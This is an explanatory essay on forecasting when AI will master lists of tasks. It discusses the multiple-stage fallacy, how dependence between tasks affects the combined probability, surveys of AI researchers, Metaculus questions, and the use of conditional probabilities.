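Small changes to each step's probability have a large effect on the result. Ten equally probable steps would each need a probability of 58% for a combined probability of 0.4%, 79% for about 10%, and 93% for about 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that they would find it hard to get above 10%. That may be true, but the reason could be that people are uncomfortable writing down high probabilities.

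### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had named this worry several years earlier in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each. After Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Trump won the nomination.

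Yudkowsky describes three errors that tend to make the product too small:

- People give each stage the probability they would give it today, when they should imagine that every earlier stage has succeeded and ask what that would have taught them.
- They overlook other routes to the outcome that skip some of the stages.
- They prefer moderate probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

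The ten-task example shows how favoring moderate probabilities can make a forecast much too low. The correct conditional probabilities start at 70% and 80%, rise to 94%, and have a product of 25%. A forecaster who considered anything above 80% overconfident would use 70% once and 80% nine times, and would get 9%.

Yudkowsky's "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example was an estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Jeff Kaufman, who had made the estimate, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would cost too much, because a world that had reached that step would probably have very cheap computers. He also saw no important alternative routes, and he had wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive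 to add stages.

He agreed that it is hard to react to an imagined surprising success as strongly as one would to a real one, but he defended the method in general. Businesses routinely multiply the rates for each step to estimate how many website visitors will become customers, and he said this works better than guessing the total. The comparison favors the method a little, since a business can measure each rate with thousands of visitors, and nobody can do that for the invention of general AI. He was right, though, that two examples can't show whether the method usually helps or harms. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting tournament had used it all the time.

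The essay *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) agrees with Yudkowsky that the method gives systematically low answers. It suggests that people put too much weight on overlooked alternative routes and too little on the links between stages. It examines the probabilities that reviewers of a report on AI takeover gave to each of the report's stages. Of 15 correlations between stages, 13 were positive, so reviewers who found one stage likely tended to find the others likely too. The essay warns readers to put almost no trust in this result because the 15 correlations aren't independent, and its author wondered whether he would have included them if they hadn't supported his view.

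Still, disagreement among experts makes the tasks dependent for anyone who doesn't know which experts to believe. Suppose half of the experts give each of our ten tasks a 95% chance, the other half give each 45%, and both groups consider the tasks independent. The average for each task is 70%, and multiplying the ten averages gives 3% again. But the optimists' chance for all ten is 60% and the pessimists' is close to zero, so someone who thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right should say 30%.

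### Why the last task can still set the date

The chance that machines master every task on a list can't be higher than the chance that they master the least likely one. If nine tasks have a 70% chance each and a tenth, cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen, has a 20% chance, the chance of all ten is less than 1% when the tasks are independent. It rises to 14% if machines master either all nine or none of them, and the kitchen task is still independent. Closer dependence between the kitchen task and the others could raise it to 20%, but it can go higher only if the kitchen task itself becomes more likely.

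In the waiting-time example, the last task accounts for ten of the 29 years and the last two for 15. The last tasks probably account for a larger share of the wait in real lists, where tasks differ in difficulty, than in the example, where all ten are equally hard. When one task is much harder than the rest, a forecaster can often estimate the date for the whole list from that task alone.

Surveys of AI researchers suggest that people don't always think about the last task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. Each respondent estimated when machines would be able to do four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. In the combined forecasts, machines had at least an even chance of being able to do nearly all of the tasks within ten years. The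 last task to reach an even chance was solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, after 27 years, around 2050.

These forecasts should not be multiplied together. If 39 independent tasks each had a 50% chance of being achieved by some date, the chance of achieving all of them by then would be about one in 550 billion, but the tasks clearly share causes. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much researcher effort, funding or training data, or with slower progress in algorithms or a slower fall in the price of computation. Respondents thought each of these had contributed substantially. But each person saw only four tasks and never had to say how success at one would change their forecast for another, so we can't tell from the answers how strong the dependence is.

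The researchers also asked when machines would be able to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was an even chance by 2047, about three years before the date for open problems in mathematics. If solving those problems counts as a task, the two dates are inconsistent, because machines can't do every task before they can do that one. Different people answered the two questions, and three years is small compared with their uncertainty. Still, the inconsistency suggests that respondents didn't arrive at 2047 by looking for the hardest task.

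Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was 2116, almost 70 years later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* treats the gap as a framing effect, a result of how the questions were worded. Grace and colleagues are less sure. They suggest that people may associate occupations more with physical work, or may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions to ignore this.

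The order of the questions may also matter. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The people who answered about tasks were not prompted to think about the hardest case. If this explains much of the gap, the later date may come from a more careful process, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, because someone who dwells on one difficult occupation may forget that a general advance could affect it.

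The gap remains in the most recent survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the date for all tasks moved earlier, to 2042, and the date for all occupations to 2098. Quoting one date instead of the other therefore changes a forecast by 56 years.

### One system, four tests

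The forecasting website Metaculus has a question about when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. A single system has to pass a version of the Turing test, resolve Winograd schemas about as well as people do, score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play. In late July 2026, the site's forecast was August 2028.

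If each test had a 70% chance of being passed by some date, the chance of all four would be 24% if they were independent, 41% if they had a correlation of 0.5, and 70% if passing any one meant passing them all. But language models already do well on two of the tests, pronouns and school mathematics, so the answer now depends mainly on the other two and on whether anyone enters one system for all four. Using a different system for each test wouldn't count. A developer also has little to gain from teaching its best model an old video game, so the date may reflect developers' priorities more than what AI can do.

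Participants on a forecasting forum have disagreed about whether passing would show generality. One thought that any single system able to pass four such different tests would have to be general enough for many other tasks. Another replied that the rules allow a developer to train one network on exactly these four tests, and that the network might be no good at anything else. For instance, the rules require the system to explain its reasoning on an exam question, which excludes a bundle of separate programs but not a network trained this way. As with earlier tests, what success would imply about other tasks depends on how the system achieved it.

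Metaculus's harder question, about the first general AI system, includes assembling a model car from instructions. Its forecast in July 2026 was October 2032, four years later than the forecast for the easier question. The two task lists also differ in other ways, so the car may not explain the gap, but a physical task could plausibly be the last one AI masters.

### Asking for conditional probabilities

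A forecaster can ask how much success at one task would change the probability of another, instead of deciding how many separate tasks a list contains. In the model with a correlation of 0.5, a task's probability rises from 70% to 80% if machines master another task by the date and falls to 48% if they don't. Both figures would be 70% if the tasks were independent, or 100% and 0% if they always succeeded or failed together.

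Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to an automated programmer by 2035. She thinks a robot that can clean unfamiliar kitchens has a 50% chance by then if the programmer exists and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Her overall probability for the robot should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%.

If she had earlier said 60%, she has to change at least one of her numbers. She can also check them in the other direction. Her chance of getting both is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, so if she learned that the robot existed, she should be 40/44, or 91%, sure that the automated programmer did too. If that seems much too high, she has probably overestimated how much the robot depends on the programmer.

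A conditional forecast should state how machines mastered the first task. "An AI designs a successful drug" could describe a narrow system like AlphaFold, which would be weak evidence about kitchen robots, or a general model that planned the whole project, which would be much stronger evidence. If both are possible, it is better to ask about each separately.

With ten tasks, even recording only whether each one has been achieved allows 1,024 combinations, too many for anyone to consider. A simpler method is to describe a few possible futures, such as one in which automated research succeeds early and one in which the supply of chips stops growing. The forecaster gives each future a probability, estimates the chance of every task within it, and multiplies those chances only within that future. The calculation with two groups of experts worked this way. The futures should include whatever could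 speed up or delay many tasks at once, or the tasks will still be dependent within each future.

Imagining a surprising success remains difficult. One partial remedy is to write down the conditional probabilities in advance and compare them with one's actual opinion when AI succeeds at a task on the list. If a forecaster said in 2024 that a certain success would raise her probability for another task by five points, and it then rose by 25, she has probably made the same mistake further down the list. It also helps to estimate the final probability directly before multiplying. If the direct estimate is 20% and the product is 0.4%, the forecaster should look for the steps that caused the gap before trusting either number.

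She can also imagine that the date has arrived and machines have mastered nine of the ten tasks, then ask which one is missing. If she keeps picking the same task, such as the kitchen robot, she should spend most of her effort estimating when machines will master it, including how much of the wait will go to building machines and testing them in real homes.
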